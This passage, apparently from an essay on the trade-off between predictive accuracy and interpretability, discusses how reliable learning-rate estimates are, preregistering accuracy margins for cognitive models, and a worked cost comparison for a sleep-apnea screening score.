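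Here, as in scientific regret minimisation, the final explanation was readable even though the best predictor wasn't. So a readable model is valuable as the end product of an investigation, but researchers don't always have to start with one.

### Comparing people by their parameters

A learning rate gives a psychologist one number to compare between patients and healthy people, or between individuals. Ma and Peters note that such comparisons are common in studies of development and psychiatric disorders. An unrestricted network has no weight that plays this role. But a learning rate has this advantage only if it is stable. In the repeated reversal task discussed earlier, the best fitting method gave a reliability of 0.56 for the learning rate after losses but only 0.01 for the learning rate after gains.

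Unreliable estimates weaken any correlation with another trait. The observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √reliability

if the other trait is measured perfectly. Suppose the true correlation between a learning rate and anxiety is 0.5. A study would need about 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting it with a perfectly reliable estimate. With a reliability of 0.56, the expected correlation falls to 0.37 and the study needs about 54 people. With a reliability of 0.01, the correlation falls to 0.05 and the study needs more than 3,000.

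Before giving up accuracy to obtain a learning rate, a researcher should check that the task can measure it. In this example, the learning rate after losses might justify a small drop in accuracy, but the learning rate after gains would not.

### Small models and readable models

Researchers often use size to measure interpretability because it is easy to count. Shah and colleagues, for example, use a program's structural cost as a stand-in for its interpretability. But of their two sniffing programs, the shallow one is easy to read but predicts poorly, while the deep one nearly matches the network but needs interpretation. Across their tasks, we also can't infer much about a program's size from a near-tie with the LSTM, since the programs that came closest had an average depth of 1.3 for frames labelled "other" and 8 for basketball.

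The shallow sniffing program still has one advantage, because a reader can see immediately that it relies on the mice's position in the cage, which is a reason to distrust it. Rudin and colleagues make the general point that a readable model doesn't necessarily make people trust it, and can also help them decide when not to.

Models with fewer parts do sometimes help people. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse than those in the other conditions at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices themselves. But Rudin and colleagues observe that people may reject a very simple account of something they know to be complicated. For lending decisions, they suggest that several small models, such as one for credit history and another for past defaults, may be easier to accept than a single very short rule.

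The meaning of the inputs can matter more than their number. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a case study with screeners who used a model to judge risk. Even simple regression models could confuse them, especially when a factor had no clear connection with risk. Similarly, a learning model with two variables is hard to understand if neither corresponds to anything a psychologist can name.

People's impressions are also a poor guide to how interpretable a model is. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites a study in which people found a black box just as explainable as a linear regression or a decision tree, possibly because the interpretable models gave them too much information.

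Shortening a model sometimes barely reduces its accuracy. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), removing parts of equations for financial decisions lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, a score suited to rare events, by at most 0.008. More drastic simplifications gave less consistent results. A researcher can therefore try several lengths and test them on readers. One test would be to give colleagues a version of the model and ten short histories of choices and rewards, then ask them to predict its next choice and explain why. If they do no better with the shorter version, shortening the model has no value for this purpose.

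### Who sets the exchange rate

According to Ma and Peters, the acceptable loss of fit depends on each researcher's "personal utility function" for models, which may include neural plausibility or the ability to learn representations from data as well as interpretability. A neuroscientist might therefore accept a network that predicts behaviour slightly worse than a cognitive model because the network is easier to relate to brain recordings.

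An obvious objection is that this lets anyone excuse a weak model. A researcher whose model loses by 2 points can say readability is worth 3, or 6 if the model loses by 5. Ma and Peters ask researchers to state their preferences, but a preference stated after the results are known can justify any outcome.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down three things before fitting the models: what the model is for, how much accuracy they will give up, and what benefit they expect in return. The benefit must be one that the results could fail to show. For example, a researcher might write, "We want to measure how people adjust after losses. We will accept accuracy up to 3 points lower. We expect the learning rate after losses to have a reliability of at least 0.5." If the reliability turns out to be 0.2, the model has not provided the benefit that was meant to justify the lower accuracy.

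The apartment experiments show why the last item matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow a clear, simple model more closely, but the data did not support this prediction. They would not have learned this if they had only asserted the benefit in a discussion section.

Researchers who use an automatic search also have to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for interpretability, as they do through the structural cost in NEAR. Rudin and colleagues say that either cross-validation or the user's preferences can determine how heavily to penalise a model for being hard to interpret. Cross-validation picks the weight that gives the best predictions, so someone willing to sacrifice accuracy must choose the weight on other grounds.

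A researcher can still set a margin that is far too generous, but reviewers can challenge it before there is a result to defend, and readers can compare it with the margins the researcher used in other studies.

### A 2-point loss in a learning experiment

An experiment might test whether anxious people learn differently from losses by having 50 anxious and 50 calm participants make 150 choices each. If a recurrent network predicts 70% of the choices and Q-learning predicts 68%, Q-learning gets about three more choices wrong per person. These errors harm nobody, so the 2-point loss in accuracy may be worth accepting if Q-learning estimates learning rates reliably.

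Suppose the researcher had set a margin of 3 points and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points across participants. The standard error of the mean gap is then 0.4, and the 90% confidence interval ends at about 2.7, below the 3-point margin, so Q-learning passes.

However, the comparison between groups needs its own margin, because a habit that Q-learning lacks may be more common among anxious people. Even if the true difference were zero, an 80% chance of showing that the two groups' gaps differ by less than 1 point would require about 274 participants per group. A margin of 2 points would require about 69 per group. With 50 per group, the researcher can defend Q-learning as a predictor but has only weak evidence that its learning rates can be meaningfully compared between the groups. A follow-up could add the most plausible missing habit to the model and check whether the difference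 in learning rates remains.

If the aim were instead to find out everything that influences people's choices, the same 2 points would be a reason to keep looking.

### A 2-point loss in a screening tool

Errors in a screening tool affect patients. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a score for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing is repeatedly interrupted during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40. Women lose 6 points. Anyone with a total above 1 screens positive and may need a diagnostic test.

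A doctor can calculate this score without a computer and see what it implies. A man of 62 screens positive because of his age alone, while a woman of 62 with no other risk factor scores −2. If the doctor thinks the score misses too many women, they can see which rule to question.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a condition. A network is 90% accurate and a short score is 88% accurate, so the score makes 200 more errors. How much those errors matter depends on whether they are missed cases or false alarms. The figures below are invented, and the cost column counts one missed case as ten false alarms.

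| Tool | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 200 | 800 | 90% | 2,800 |
| Short score, extra errors are false alarms | 200 | 1,000 | 88% | 3,000 |
| Short score, extra errors are missed cases | 400 | 800 | 88% | 4,800 |
| Nobody screens positive | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 10,000 |

The two versions of the score have the same accuracy, but one costs 7% more than the network and the other 71% more. A diagnostic test will correct most false alarms, but people who screen negative may never get that test. The clinic should therefore define its margin in terms of missed cases and false alarms, not accuracy.

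The score might recover some of the loss in everyday use. Rudin and colleagues point out that people are more likely to make a typing error when entering 130 inputs than when entering five. If each entry has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 12% of the longer forms contain a mistake, compared with 0.5% of the shorter ones. If one faulty form in five then gives the wrong result, typing errors add roughly 240 wrong results for the network and 10 for the score. That difference more than offsets the score's 200 extra errors. But a network restricted to the same five inputs would avoid those typing errors too, so the clinic should test that version before attributing the improvement to readability.

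The clinic also needs to test the tools with the staff who will use them, because the fashion company's employees did worse when they overruled a model they thought they understood. It could randomly assign staff to use either the score or the network, then count the missed cases and false alarms in their final decisions. If the score still misses 200 more people with the condition than the network does, being able to calculate it by hand is a poor reason to choose it.
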